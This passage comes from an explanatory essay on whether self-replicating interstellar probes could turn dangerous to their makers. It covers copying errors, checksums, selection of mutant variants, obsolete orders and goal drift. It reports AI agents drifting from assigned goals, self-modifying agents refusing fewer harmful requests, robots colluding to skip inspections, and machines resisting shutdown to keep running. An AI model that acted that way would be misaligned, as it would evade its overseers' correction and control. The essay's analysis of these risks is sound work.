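So far we have assumed that the success rate stays the same from one generation to the next. Axel Kowald of Newcastle University's Institute for Ageing argues that it would fall, because imperfect machines would build slightly worse machines, which would build worse ones still. He borrows the idea from cell biology. Ribosomes make a cell's proteins and are partly made of proteins that earlier ribosomes built. If their accuracy is below a certain threshold, each generation makes more mistakes than the last until production collapses, which biologists call an "error catastrophe". Living cells normally operate above the threshold, where the error rate settles at a stable level.

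Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, illustrates the process with what he calls a toy model. A probe's working quality S after n generations is

S(n) = qⁿ,

where q is the fraction of function that survives each copying. The time needed to make the next copy is

T(n) = k ÷ (S(n) − S_d),

where S_d is the quality at which copying becomes impossible and k sets the overall speed. Kowald assumes that each copying loses 5 per cent of function, so q is 0.95, and that copying stops when quality falls to 10 per cent. He sets k at 425, which makes the first replication take 500 years. By the fortieth generation, according to his formula, it takes about 15,000 years. After about 45 generations copying stops altogether.

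With stars 5 light-years apart and probes flying at 1 per cent of the speed of light, the lineage of probes covers its first 100 light-years in 29,000 years. The next 100 take another 114,000 years, and the lineage never gets past 225 light-years. Kowald meant this limit to explain why we see no alien probes. The limit is less reassuring for the makers, because their home is at the centre of the sphere that the probes reach.

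The outcome depends heavily on the assumed 5 per cent loss. With a 1 per cent loss of function per copy, the same model gives about 229 generations and a range of more than 1,100 light-years. With a 0.1 per cent loss, it gives about 2,300 generations and 11,500 light-years.

Kowald concedes that engineers could build a probe accurate enough to avoid the catastrophe, but he thinks they would have no reason to. Greater accuracy means rejecting more parts and building more inspection equipment, which slows the copying. Makers with finite lives would prefer quick results from nearby stars to a lineage that still worked 40,000 years later. This is a plausible guess about explorers, but makers who wanted to settle distant stars, or to leave something that would outlast their own civilisation, might accept slower copying for the sake of accuracy.

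Ellery replies that probes can preserve their instructions almost perfectly. They can store several copies and compare them, or use error-correcting codes, which add extra bits that let a computer detect and repair mistakes. The Golay code, for example, turns 12 bits of data into a block of 23 and can correct up to three wrong bits in the block. In his 2025 paper, Ellery says that this protection rules out a cumulative error catastrophe.

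That isn't enough for Kowald's version of the problem. He says the errors he describes could build up without a single bit changing in the probe's computers. For example, a worn machine can cut a bearing badly even from a perfect drawing.

Ellery's better answer, given in one sentence of the same paper, is that precise measurement and calibration could maintain manufacturing quality over the generations. A factory could, for instance, check lengths against the wavelength of light from a particular kind of atom, which is the same at every star and doesn't change over time. Errors would then stop accumulating, because each generation would correct its tools against that wavelength instead of copying its parent's tools. The factory would still have to build accurate enough measuring instruments, and Kowald's point about the resources they require still applies.

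Error correction also depends on closure, because the codes protect data only while the factory has working memory and processors. A factory that can't replace its computers will eventually lose its instructions, however well it encodes them. Kowald's model covers only machines that get steadily worse, not machines that still work but have been changed by errors.

### Which failures are permanent?

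A factory becomes permanently harmless if it loses something it needs and can't make. It might use its last chip, or lose its only furnace along with every machine that could build another. A neighbouring factory of the same design probably couldn't help, since it would be short of the same parts.

A factory that can no longer launch probes can't spread, but if it can still repair itself, it could remain dangerous to anyone who comes to its star. This matters most for settlement machines, because their makers intended people to go there.

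The slow decline of a lineage offers little protection on a human timescale. In the 8 per cent example, 100 factories take 20 generations to dwindle to about one. That is 20,000 years with Kowald's initial figures of 500 years for building and 500 for travel, and 220,000 years with Barlow's full-length hops. Some factories could still be launching probes long after their makers had forgotten them.

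If the factory has the parts and tools to repair damage, that damage may only delay production, even if a repair robot takes centuries to reach it.

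## Could copying errors make the machines dangerous?

A copying error is an unintended difference between a probe's stored design and its copy's. Most such errors would either break the copy or have no effect. An error is dangerous only if the altered machine can still reproduce and now does something its makers wanted to prevent.

People have worried about this for decades. Freitas and Merkle quote an early passage in which the computer scientist Michael Arbib described machines that spread outward from their home planet, reproducing at regular distances, and asked, "What if they start to mutate?" Gregory Benford, a physicist who also writes science fiction, was sure that they would. In *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, a collection of readers' letters published in Physics Today in March 1982, he argued that no copying process is perfect and that cosmic rays would steadily alter the machines.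 He warned that altered probes might compete with their makers for raw materials at other stars, or that a deranged one might return home and try to destroy the biosphere. A year later, Sagan and Newman argued that the danger of mutation would keep any prudent civilisation from building such probes.

### How selection could spread an error

Things evolve by natural selection if they multiply, their offspring resemble them, and some offspring have heritable differences that affect how well they survive or reproduce. Self-replicating probes multiply and hand down their instructions by design. Whether they evolve therefore depends on how many copying errors go uncorrected and what those errors do.

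Suppose the makers limit each factory to mining 10 asteroids, and the limit is stored as a binary number. A single flipped bit can turn 10 into 1,034. The altered factory mines far more metal, so it builds more probes, each of which carries the new limit. Its descendants could eventually outnumber the factories with the old limit, even though they are no more hostile or intelligent.

Selection favours this variant because it reproduces more, so the restraints most at risk are those that slow reproduction, such as mining limits and lengthy inspections. A rule against landing on inhabited planets might barely slow a factory's reproduction, so losing it would bring little advantage, but an error could still delete it by chance. A factory could also lose the ability to recognise an emergency order and go on reproducing normally, because building a probe doesn't require that ability. Its descendants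 would inherit the defect, and it would go undetected until somebody sent the order.

Selection can take a long time to make a rare variant common. As an illustration, suppose that ordinary machines double in number every 500 years, that a variant doubles every 400 years, and that the variant starts as one machine in a million. After t years,

variants ÷ ordinary machines = 10⁻⁶ × 2^(t/400 − t/500) = 10⁻⁶ × 2^(t/2,000).

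The ratio doubles every 2,000 years. It has to double about 20 times to grow a millionfold, so the variants catch up after about 40,000 years.

This assumes unlimited resources. In 40,000 years the ordinary machines would double 80 times, and a million of them would become about 10³⁰, far more than the number of stars in the galaxy. If growth stopped at 400 billion machines, roughly one for each star on the higher estimates, it would stop after about 9,300 years, though real probes couldn't cross the galaxy that quickly. At that point only 25 machines in every million would be variants, but there would still be 10 million of them, and they could do a lot of damage.

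Selection among factories would be slower still if the probes made long hops. With Barlow's 100-light-year hops, each generation takes 11,000 years, so 40,000 years is less than four generations. The robots inside a single factory could reproduce much faster. If ordinary robots doubled every five years and a variant doubled every four, the variant would catch up in about 400 years, again assuming unlimited resources. A factory that has run unattended for a few thousand years might therefore be at greater risk from changes among its own robots than from changes among distant probes.

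### Can engineers build machines that don't evolve?

Von Neumann wanted his machines to evolve. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, quotes his requirement that they have "the ability to undergo inheritable mutations". Freitas and Merkle explain that he was interested in how machines could produce more complicated machines, so he chose a design that could survive some kinds of mutation. The makers of a probe would instead want machines that could not evolve.

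Freitas and Merkle suggest storing the design as a blueprint instead of a recipe. A recipe lists the steps of construction. A change to an early step can alter everything that follows, while changes to later steps make finer adjustments, so mutations can produce a wide range of variation, from slight to radical, for selection to act on. A blueprint describes the finished parts and how they fit together, so small errors are less likely to produce useful new designs.

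The nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler argued that machines built from mechanical parts are brittle, because a part that changes shape usually no longer fits the others. Reaching a different working design would take several matching changes at once. He thought that building a self-replicating system that could evolve would be a separate and difficult task.

Some experimental evidence supports the idea that something can replicate without being able to evolve. LaBar and colleagues, in *Does self-replication imply evolvability?* (2015), used Avida, a system in which small computer programs copy themselves and mutate. Most work with Avida starts with a program written by a person, which might explain why its descendants evolve so readily. LaBar's team instead searched for random sequences of code that happened to copy themselves, and tested whether those could evolve too. Ellery and Eiben,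 in *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, take the results to mean that self-replication doesn't guarantee the capacity to evolve. A program that copies itself can't evolve if every possible mutation stops it from copying.

It would be hard to make a whole probe that brittle. A bearing of the wrong size jams, but many of the restraints that the makers care about, such as a limit on mining, would be numbers or short rules that an error can change without damaging anything else. An interstellar probe also has to cope with unfamiliar materials, so its designers can't make it as inflexible as a machine that works only in a prepared environment.

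### Stopping a corrupted copy from starting

Tipler accepted that probes might mutate. He argued, according to Wiley, that engineers have foresight, which evolution lacks, and can build in restrictions so fundamental that a mutated probe would never start working and so would have no descendants.

Wiley suggests that a simple checksum might be enough. A checksum is a short number that a computer calculates from a much longer set of data. The probe calculates it again from its own instructions and compares the result with the original value. If the two differ, something has changed. Freitas and Merkle describe using the checksum as an activation key. If the key is wrong, the new machine stops all further construction, marks itself for disposal or destroys itself.

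An n-bit checksum has 2ⁿ possible values, so a randomly corrupted set of instructions has about a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of matching by luck. Suppose a lineage makes 4 × 10¹¹ copies, and suppose, absurdly, that every one of them is corrupted. The number that pass a 32-bit checksum is then

4 × 10¹¹ ÷ 2³² ≈ 93.

With a 256-bit checksum, the expected number of undetected corrupted copies is about 3 × 10⁻⁶⁶, which is effectively zero. If only one copy in a million were corrupted, even the 32-bit checksum would probably catch them all. Most corrupted copies that passed the check would be too badly damaged to work.

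Wiley supports the argument with the example of ordinary computer memory. The usual kind stores each bit as a tiny electric charge that leaks away, so the computer has to keep restoring it. Computers all over the world do this constantly, and very few errors escape both detection and correction. This is good evidence that engineers can preserve data, but people also replace those computers every few years, while an abandoned factory would have to replace its own memory.

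### Repairing the instructions

A checksum can reject a bad copy but can't repair it. Ellery and Eiben want to prevent evolution in self-replicating machines on the Moon by correcting errors before a machine passes them on. They propose keeping perhaps five copies of the instructions and taking a majority vote, as the Space Shuttle did with its five computers. They would also add several layers of error-correcting codes.

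By one estimate, human cells make about one error for every 100 million units of DNA copied. Space systems reportedly achieve one wrong bit in a billion routinely, and the proposed target for a population of up to a million lunar machines is one in 10¹⁵. A lineage that spread across the galaxy would need a much lower error rate, but voting, which compares several copies and keeps the majority value, can greatly reduce errors.

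The table assumes that each probe's instructions are 10¹² bits long (125 gigabytes, an invented figure), each stored copy has one wrong bit in a billion, and errors in different copies are independent. The majority is wrong about a bit only if at least two of three copies, or three of five, are wrong at that same bit.

| Stored copies | Chance that a given bit is wrong after voting | Expected wrong bits in 400 billion probes |
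|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁹ | 400 trillion |
| 3 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 1.2 million |
| 5 | 10⁻²⁶ | 0.004 |

So five copies could be enough to carry the instructions to every star in the galaxy without a single wrong bit. Probes don't have to be infallible, which answers the objection by Henriette, John and Miroslav Nadj, in another letter to Physics Today, that an infallible machine would need infinite energy. According to Ellery and Eiben, the resources needed for error correction grow only linearly while the error rate falls exponentially.

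However, this protection depends on the errors being independent. If the machine that writes all five copies has a fault, it may put the same error in each of them, and the vote will not remove it. The factory must also compare its copies often enough. If it shuts down for so long that 1 per cent of the bits in each copy go bad, the majority will be wrong at about one bit in 100,000, or about 10 million errors in a set of 10¹² bits. A factory in that state should fail its checksum and stay off, and without the checksum it would probably break.

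Ellery and Eiben say it may be more accurate to describe evolution as slowed than halted, since errors will eventually appear if the population keeps growing. Their other safeguards include withholding scarce materials from the lunar machines. In *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, Ellery (2022) notes that, of the measures he lists from their earlier work, only error correction would also suit an interstellar probe.

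### Are runaway probes less likely than cancer?

Wiley compares runaway replication to cancer, in which cells escape the body's limits on their growth. A human body goes through about 10¹⁶ cell divisions in a lifetime, and many people never develop a malignant tumour. Exploring the galaxy would take only about 10¹¹ probe copies, one for each star. Because there would be 100,000 times fewer probe copies than cell divisions, Wiley concludes that the risk of runaway replication should be about 1/100,000 of one person's risk of cancer. He thinks good engineering could reduce it much further.

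If a person's lifetime risk of cancer is 40 per cent, used here as a round figure, Wiley's ratio gives the probes a risk of 4 in a million. But this requires the copying of a probe to be as safe as the division of a cell. The implied chance of a runaway is

0.4 ÷ 10¹⁶ = 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ per copy,

or one in 25 quadrillion. No one has built even one self-replicating factory, so there is no record of failures to compare with this. If the true chance were one in 10 billion per copy, which would still be extraordinarily good for a complicated machine, exploring the galaxy would produce about ten runaways.

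Wiley also counts only the copying of whole probes. If each factory built 100,000 robots over its lifetime, and those robots could build others, there would be about 10¹⁶ acts of copying across the galaxy. That is as many as the cell divisions in a human life, so the 100,000-fold difference would disappear. Not every faulty robot could start a new line of probes, just as not every damaged cell starts a tumour.

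The low rate of cancer per cell division also depends on the body's defences. Wiley mentions that the body repairs damaged DNA, detects harmful cells and makes some cells kill themselves. He then applies the resulting success rate to the probes without showing that they would have equivalent defences. Immune cells can reach a tumour from elsewhere in the same body, but the nearest healthy factory might be several light-years from a runaway one and have no weapons or instructions to intervene.

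Ellery describes cancer as a form of evolution in which selection often favours cells that have lost their repair mechanisms. Without repair, further mutations are more likely, and some help the tumour grow. The same could happen to a factory that stopped inspecting its products, since it would build faster at first and also let more errors through. Ellery also discusses a theory that dividing is the natural state of every cell, and says this wouldn't be true of a self-replicating machine. That may be so for a lunar robot that copies itself only when told to, but it is less reassuring for a probe programmed to build more probes.

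A runaway lineage could also threaten its makers' whole species, whereas a cancer usually threatens only the person who has it. A risk that one patient would happily accept might therefore be too high for a civilisation. If there were 8 billion makers and a runaway always killed them all, a risk of 4 in a million would mean an average loss of 32,000 lives. That figure is far too pessimistic as a forecast, because a runaway might never come near the makers.

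### What a checksum would miss

The checker itself can fail. Suppose that in one copy out of every billion, an error makes the checking program report a match whatever it reads. Among 400 billion probes, about 400 would have no protection. When one of these built a daughter, it could pass on the faulty program, which would then approve itself. A longer checksum wouldn't help. Designers could require several checkers to agree, preferably ones that work in different ways, so that a single mistake couldn't disable them all.

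Wiley would also expect the parent probe to check its daughter. He assumes that an advanced civilisation's probes would be at least as intelligent as people, and so would easily recognise a severely abnormal daughter. He suggests that if we can't imagine a group of brilliant and wise humans turning into a cancer as they explored the galaxy, we shouldn't expect it of the probes. But Barlow's probes would be much less intelligent, perhaps deliberately. Even a brilliant parent could inspect its daughter only before launch, and cosmic rays might damage the daughter during a flight of thousands of years. The daughter would have to check itself on arrival, using equipment that had been through the same flight.

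A checksum would also miss physical faults like those Kowald described, which don't alter the stored instructions. Freitas and Merkle quote the nanotechnology writer Chris Phoenix warning that a faulty robot arm might tend to build other arms with the same fault. They also quote Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of artificial intelligence, comparing such defects to prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold in the same way. Kowald's faults make each generation work less well, but others could leave the factory working normally. For example, a factory might build ore scales that make every load seem lighter than it is, and use them to calibrate the next set. It would then take more ore than permitted, and so would its daughters. Checking the scales against an independent physical standard would reveal the problem.

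A checksum also can't detect a mistake in the original design. If the makers wrote the mining limit badly, every perfect copy would contain the same bad rule, and error correction would undo any copying error that happened to fix it. One reason to allow some variation is that a flaw is then less likely to affect every factory in the same way.

After it is built, a factory might learn which ores are easiest to process, or adjust the network that controls its robots. If it passes this knowledge to its daughters, their software will legitimately differ from the original and won't match the old checksum. A new checksum would only show that the daughter had received exactly what the parent had learned, including anything harmful. Freitas and Merkle warn that replicators become less safe as they gather more varied information and pass more of it to their offspring.

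Ellery and Eiben would prevent this by fixing the strengths of the connections in each machine's neural network before it starts work. They admit that no two hand-built or printed analogue circuits are quite the same, so each network may need some adjustment to work properly. On the Moon, people could make those adjustments or send a new design, but a probe at an unfamiliar star would have to manage without them. Ellery accepts in his 2025 paper that a self-replicating probe would need a fairly capable artificial intelligence, which its makers would have to constrain. Forbidding the probe to learn at all could make it safer but much less likely to succeed.

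### How much of the danger comes from copying errors?

Random errors in the stored instructions probably account for only a small part of the danger from a carefully designed lineage. Engineers already know how to detect and correct such errors, and doing so takes few resources compared with building a starship. The protection would have to include several copies of the instructions, more than one checker and a supply of working memory. It would also have to cover adjustable numerical settings and rarely used safety programs, since a machine is most likely to keep working despite errors in those.

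The risk would be much larger if the makers were careless or in a hurry. Kowald expects explorers to accept less accurate copying to get results sooner. A design that tolerates errors so that it can keep reproducing also produces more variants for selection to act on. Makers who expected to stay in contact might also leave some of the checking to people at home, and those checks would stop once contact was lost.

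Physical defects that a factory passes on are harder to assess. They depend on how the factory makes and calibrates its tools, and nobody has designed such a factory in enough detail to estimate how often defects would occur. Most would probably make the factory less efficient, not more dangerous. Learned behaviour is a more serious concern, because a factory could change its behaviour in response to its surroundings even if its original instructions remained correct.

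## Could the machines turn dangerous without any copying error?

A factory could endanger its makers even if every copy of its instructions were perfect. The instructions might be out of date or make it compete with other machines. A factory that learns could also move away from its original purpose, and one that plans ahead might act to keep itself running.

### Old orders, carried out faithfully

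Suppose a company sends settlement machines to a star 20 light-years away at 1 per cent of the speed of light, and plans to send the colonists in a second ship. It orders the machines to build living space and keep enlarging it until the colonists arrive, to admit only ships that transmit a secret code, and to keep everything else away from the site. These orders are reasonable because the company doesn't yet know how many colonists will go, and the site needs protection from stray asteroids and rival companies.

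The company goes bankrupt 600 years later, and the second ship never leaves. The machines arrive in year 2,000 and finish the first square kilometre of living space in year 3,000. They then enlarge it by 1 per cent a year, so after t more years its area in square kilometres is

1.01^t.

The factory was supposed to stop work when the colonists arrived, but they never come, so it keeps growing. After 1,000 years it covers about 21,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Wales. After 2,000 years it covers about 440 million square kilometres, or 86 per cent of the area of the Earth's surface.

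In year 5,000 a ship arrives. Its crew belong to the makers' species, but their ancestors lived through a collapse that destroyed the company's records, and they have no code. The machines challenge the ship by radio, in a format that nobody has used for thousands of years. When the ship keeps coming without replying, the machines treat it like an asteroid on the same course, and push it away or break it up. Even if the machines only kept the doors shut, the crew could die if they were counting on the site for air or fuel.

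The code can no longer identify strangers. Suppose half the ships that might visit belong to the makers' species and the rest belong to strangers, who never have the code. While the makers' records survive, only 1 per cent of their ships lack the code, so a ship without it belongs to strangers about 99 times in 100. Once the records are gone, none of the makers' ships has the code, so a ship without it is as likely to belong to the makers' species as to strangers.

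The same thing already happens on a small scale with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user with some independence. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), which classifies their failures, describes permissions that stay in force after the conditions they were granted under have changed, without anyone renewing or narrowing them.

The obvious objection is that competent designers wouldn't write such orders. They could cap the living space and adopt Barlow's simplest rule for a probe that meets alien intelligence, which is to report home and wait for instructions. Settlement machines that carry the makers' genetic data could also recognise the visitors by their biology.

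These precautions would prevent the disaster in the example, but they have drawbacks. The company wanted the code partly to keep out rivals of its own species, and a biological test would let them in. A machine that waits for instructions may wait forever, which is safe but doesn't produce a colony. Makers who badly wanted a home ready on arrival might give the more dangerous orders.

### Competition for metal and sunlight

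Moravec's abandoned robots competed because their owners had built them to. Machines without such a drive could still compete if each had its own target. Suppose two factories share an asteroid belt with enough metal for 1,500 probes, and each has orders to build 1,000. Mining fast secures a factory more of the metal but wastes some. The table uses invented figures to show how many probes one factory can build.

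| | The other mines slowly | The other mines fast |
|---|---|---|
| It mines slowly | 750 | 350 |
| It mines fast | 1,000 | 600 |

Each factory does better by mining fast, whatever the other does. But if both mine fast, they build 600 probes each, when they could have built 750 each by both mining slowly. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Each factory would also have an incentive to claim asteroids early and guard its stockpile.

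The makers of a single mission could easily avoid this by programming the factories to maximise their joint output. Barlow's neighbouring factories would coordinate their exploration, and he thinks we could already write the algorithm for that. But different missions might reach the same star. Wiley assumes that a society could launch up to ten missions over the centuries. Those launched by rival companies or governments might share no such rule.

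Moravec expected little open warfare because fighting wastes energy, which makes sense between equals. If the winner gains 100 units of energy, an attacker that uses 60 units fighting and has an even chance of winning loses 10 units on average. But against a victim that can hardly resist, the attacker might use only 1 unit and win 99 per cent of the time, for an average gain of 98. A small colony of people in the same system could be such a victim.

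Machines might also prey on each other. Wiley discusses a proposal by Chyba and Hand that mutated probes would hunt the others and so stop them from spreading. Predation might not need a mutation, since a factory programmed to collect the most easily obtained metal could start dismantling its neighbour's robots. Wiley doubts that predators could catch up with their prey, because the prey would fly outward at full speed and the predators would also have to stop at each star to reproduce.

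*Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes* (2019) tests the idea with the Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists use for animals. In their simplest form, with x prey and y predators, they are

dx/dt = ax − bxy

dy/dt = cxy − dy.

Here a is the prey's growth rate, b is how effectively predators destroy prey, c is how fast predators multiply by eating them, and d is the predators' death rate. Both populations hold steady when x = d/c and y = a/b, so the prey can survive indefinitely alongside their predators. The simulations add limits on local resources and let probes move between stars. The populations sometimes oscillate and sometimes settle down, but many prey survive across the galaxy either way. The makers therefore couldn't count on their abandoned machines to wipe each other out.

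### Learning, redesign and corrupted updates

Goal drift is a change in what a machine pursues in practice, whether or not its stored design has changed. Michaud suggests that a probe's artificial intelligence might change on a long journey by connecting data in new ways, and make choices that its senders never intended. Suppose a factory has to search each world for life before mining it, but is also rewarded for launching probes quickly. It learns that shortening the search rarely makes a difference. After a thousand years of small cuts to the search, it still checks each world, but so briefly that it would miss almost any life there.

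Drift can be hard to distinguish from sensible adaptation, and *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) finds no accepted criterion for doing so. An agent that changes its priorities because of new military intelligence is adapting well, while one that pursues a mistaken idea of what its commander wanted has drifted. A factory's makers could review its record and correct it if it had drifted, but an abandoned factory has nobody to do this.

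A factory could also accept a corrupted update. Barlow wants to be able to improve his machines after launch, but he warns that this would make them more vulnerable to mutations and computer viruses. Under his plan, each factory takes instructions from the factory that sent it, and a factory near Earth might send out 1,000 to 10,000 probes. One corrupted factory could therefore pass bad instructions to thousands of others.

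Corrupted updates could spread much faster than copying errors. A copying error affects only a probe's descendants, and by Barlow's figures, a probe takes 11,000 years to travel 100 light-years and start launching its own probes. A short radio message covers the same distance in 100 years and can change existing factories.

The makers could protect updates with digital signatures, which let a factory confirm who wrote a message without being able to forge one. This works well if only the makers can sign, but then nobody can correct a software fault after contact is lost. If the makers let each factory write updates for its daughters, a signature only proves that an update came from the parent, which may itself have drifted.

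Another defence is to let the factory learn new methods but store its goals and prohibitions in memory it can't alter. Experiments on AI agents suggest this may not be enough.

### Experiments with AI agents

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four language models, the kind of program behind chatbots, manage a fictional investment fund. Each model had a goal, such as maximising profit. The models then received emails and news stories favouring a competing goal, such as cutting carbon emissions, but were not ordered to switch. A drift score of 0 meant that a model's investments followed its original goal at least as closely as they did without this pressure, and 1 was the maximum. When the instructions simply stated the profit goal, the scores after 30 rounds ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. Telling the models that profit was their only goal reduced the drift considerably.

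In a harder test, the models had to pursue profit for a while and then go back to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially from the emissions goal after 16 rounds of pursuing profit, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to it almost entirely after 64. The models were worse at selling the shares they no longer needed than at buying the right new ones. Settlement machines could fail similarly if they switched to a new task but left the old task's equipment running.

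Newer models resist this pressure better. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, found that all the models they tested except GPT-4o mini kept to the profit goal for 30 rounds, apart from minor fluctuations. But when newer models took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, several continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted the drift. Most recovered better in a simulated emergency room, so the effect depends on the task. An abandoned factory could face the same problem, because it must keep replacing its computers and each new one would probably start from its predecessor's records.

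The experiments most directly relevant to locked goals involve agents that change themselves. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) let a programming agent build a memory of strategies from its past work. The agent refused 99.4 per cent of requests for harmful code before it had this memory and 54.4 per cent after three rounds of learning, although the underlying model hadn't changed. In a separate test, models that trained themselves gradually became less safe over 200 steps.

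Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026), in *SEABench*, tested personal assistants that could rewrite their own instructions, memory or tools. Designers might allow such changes because they raised the share of tasks completed from 35.7 to 47.2 per cent. But they also led to unsafe behaviour in 316 of 720 tests, while unchanged versions had no failures. That comparison exaggerates the difference, because the researchers searched for tests that only the altered assistants would fail. Across all the candidate tests, the altered assistants failed 32 per cent and the unchanged ones 24 per cent. A common cause of failure was that an assistant turned a shortcut that had helped with one task into a rule for every task. For example, one assistant built a tool that hid private information only on request.

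Drift doesn't always lead towards harm. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) tested programming agents on 12 tasks in a row. Their instructions favoured one value over another, while comments in the code argued for the opposite. When told to put efficiency ahead of security, GPT-5 mini was disobeying in all ten runs by the ninth task. It rarely drifted when given the reverse instruction. Two of the three models mostly drifted towards security and privacy, which the researchers think those models already valued strongly, but the third drifted away from privacy.

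Drift can also happen during real work. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* describes a Claude agent that ran an office vending business for three weeks. Customers repeatedly talked it into cutting prices and giving away stock, and it bought a live fish. It was still trying to make a profit when the business went broke. The drift was visible in the accumulated results but not in any single conversation.

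Machines could also go wrong together. Suppose the robots in a factory have orders to work separately, but they find a way to exchange messages and agree to skip an inspection that slows them all down. They would be coordinating without approval, even though none was a faulty copy.

The experiments provide very little evidence about machines running for centuries. The trading experiments lasted a few dozen rounds, and the researchers applied much heavier pressure than an isolated factory would probably face. A factory's software might also work quite differently from a language model.

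Even a perfect record in such tests would be weak evidence of long-term reliability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted in its purchases in 240 runs of the temporary-goal tests, each with 10 scored rounds, or 2,400 rounds in all. By a standard rule of thumb, if something never happens in n independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, which here is one in 800 per round. A factory that made one important decision a day at that failure rate would go wrong after about two years on average. To have an even chance of lasting 1,000 years without failing, it would need a failure rate of about one in 527,000 per decision, and confirming that would take some 1.6 million rounds without a failure. Rounds within a run aren't really independent, so the number of rounds needed is probably higher.

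### Would a capable machine want to keep running?

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that almost any advanced goal-seeking machine would try to protect itself and acquire resources unless its designers prevented it. His example was a robot built to play chess, which can't win games while it is switched off and could win more with more computing power. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He claimed that very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones, including surviving, keeping one's goals unchanged and gathering resources. He expected a superintelligence with no rivals and a suitable goal to spread in all directions using von Neumann probes.

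A factory with orders to launch as many probes as possible fits this argument well, because it could always use another asteroid to build more probes, and a stop order would reduce the number it could launch. A factory ordered to launch ten probes and then shut down would have much less reason to resist. Bostrom has pointed out that even a limited goal might not be safe, because a machine could keep using resources to become more certain that it had met the target. A designer could avoid this by telling the machine to stop when it was reasonably sure.

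In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to examine what rational agents would do if their desires were chosen at random. He found that they would tend to leave less to chance, preserve their desires and keep later options open. He found no such tendency towards the other intermediate goals on Bostrom's list, and concluded that the argument gives at most weak support to predictions of catastrophe. This is a serious objection to claims about machines in general, but a factory's goals wouldn't be chosen at random, since its makers would have built it to gather material and reproduce.

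Eubanks (2008), in *Survival Strategies*, argues that a perfectly logical robot may have no reason to prefer existence to non-existence. It couldn't even decide what to ask first, because its first question could logically be "What should my first question be?" It would need something like an emotion to set its priorities. This doesn't refute Omohundro, whose machines start with a goal, but it shows that the danger comes from the goals the makers supply, not from intelligence alone.

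Capable machines should be less prone to drift if Bostrom is right that machines would guard their goals, but they could still fail to keep them. Eubanks imagines a robot with a rule against destroying itself. To survive in changing conditions, it must be able to rewrite its own program, so it has to check that no rewrite will ever lead it to drop the rule. Each change could lead to others, and the robot would have to follow them all. This is a version of Alan Turing's halting problem, which no single method can solve for every possible program. Under Rice's theorem, a related result, the same is true of any non-trivial property of a program's behaviour, which would include never harming the makers.

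This limit applies to programs in general. As Eubanks acknowledges, people can still prove things about particular programs, and researchers are developing tools to do so. Designers could restrict a factory to changes it can prove safe, but it would then have to reject many useful ones.

### Would wise explorers go wrong in the same way?

Wiley thinks that fears like these underestimate the probes. He blames "biological bias", the belief that computers can't have the intellectual power or mental richness of people. He distinguishes between a reckless species slightly more advanced than us, which adds self-replication to a fairly simple probe, and one at least a thousand years ahead of us, which builds brilliant and benevolent explorers. He asks us to judge the more advanced probes by whether we can imagine wise and brilliant human explorers turning into a galactic cancer.

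The test counts somewhat against the literal cancer, since it is hard to picture human colonists converting every planet into more colonists. But much less than that could harm the makers, and human history has many milder cases. The Moriori settled the Chatham Islands, several hundred kilometres east of New Zealand, around 1500 and later gave up killing in war. In 1835 members of two Māori tribes, who shared ancestry with the Moriori, invaded the islands and killed or enslaved them. Three centuries of separation had made the two peoples strangers. The isolated group had become the more peaceful one, so separation doesn't always make the distant branch dangerous.

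Readers of Michaud's essay made a similar point about the future while defending interstellar travel. One argued that a human colony is itself a kind of self-reproducing machine, and that colonies could also "mutate" into aggressive ones. Another asked why we should trust our biological descendants more than the machines we build. Their argument shows that it would be unfair to single out the machines, but not that the machines are safe. If we can easily imagine human colonists turning against home after a few centuries, then probes just like them could do so too.

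Wiley's test also assumes that the explorers are wise. People can be brilliant without being wise, and the makers would have to know how to build both qualities into a machine and preserve them.

A wise parent might also miss slow changes, because it would judge its daughter by its own current values. Suppose each parent rejects any daughter whose goals differ from its own by more than 1 per cent on some scale, and each daughter differs by 0.5 per cent. No parent would reject its daughter, but after 100 generations the goals would have moved by 50 per cent if all the changes were in the same direction, or typically by only about 5 per cent if the directions were random. Comparing each daughter's goals with the makers' original goals would help, provided that the parent still interpreted the original goals as the makers had.

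Deliberately limiting the probes' intelligence, as Barlow suggests we might, would protect against different dangers. A narrow machine probably couldn't redesign its own goals or plan for its own survival. But it would be more likely to follow an obsolete order to the letter, and it couldn't work out that a ship without the code might be carrying its makers' descendants. It would also cope badly with anything its designers hadn't foreseen. Eubanks raises the same difficulty about adaptability. Too much could produce machines that come back to compete with their makers, and too little would leave them helpless in unexpected conditions. He suspects there may be no "sweet spot" in between.

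## Could the machines reach and harm their makers' home?

A factory cannot harm people on the makers' home planet, however badly it goes wrong, until something crosses the space between the two stars. Suppose the factory is 10 light-years away and has Barlow's replication time of 1,000 years. At 1 per cent of the speed of light, the first probe takes 1,000 years to get there, the factory takes 1,000 years to build, and whatever it sends home takes another 1,000, so nothing can come back in less than 3,000 years. At 10 per cent of the speed of light, each flight takes 100 years and the total drops to 1,200.

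The makers might also see the return ship set off, because the light from its engines would get home first. If the ship covers a distance D at speed v, and c is the speed of light, the warning is

D/v − D/c.

| Distance | Earliest return at 1 per cent of light speed | Warning | Earliest return at 10 per cent | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 light-years | 1,840 years | 416 years | 1,084 years | 38 years |
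| 10 light-years | 3,000 years | 990 years | 1,200 years | 90 years |
| 100 light-years | 21,000 years | 9,900 years | 3,000 years | 900 years |

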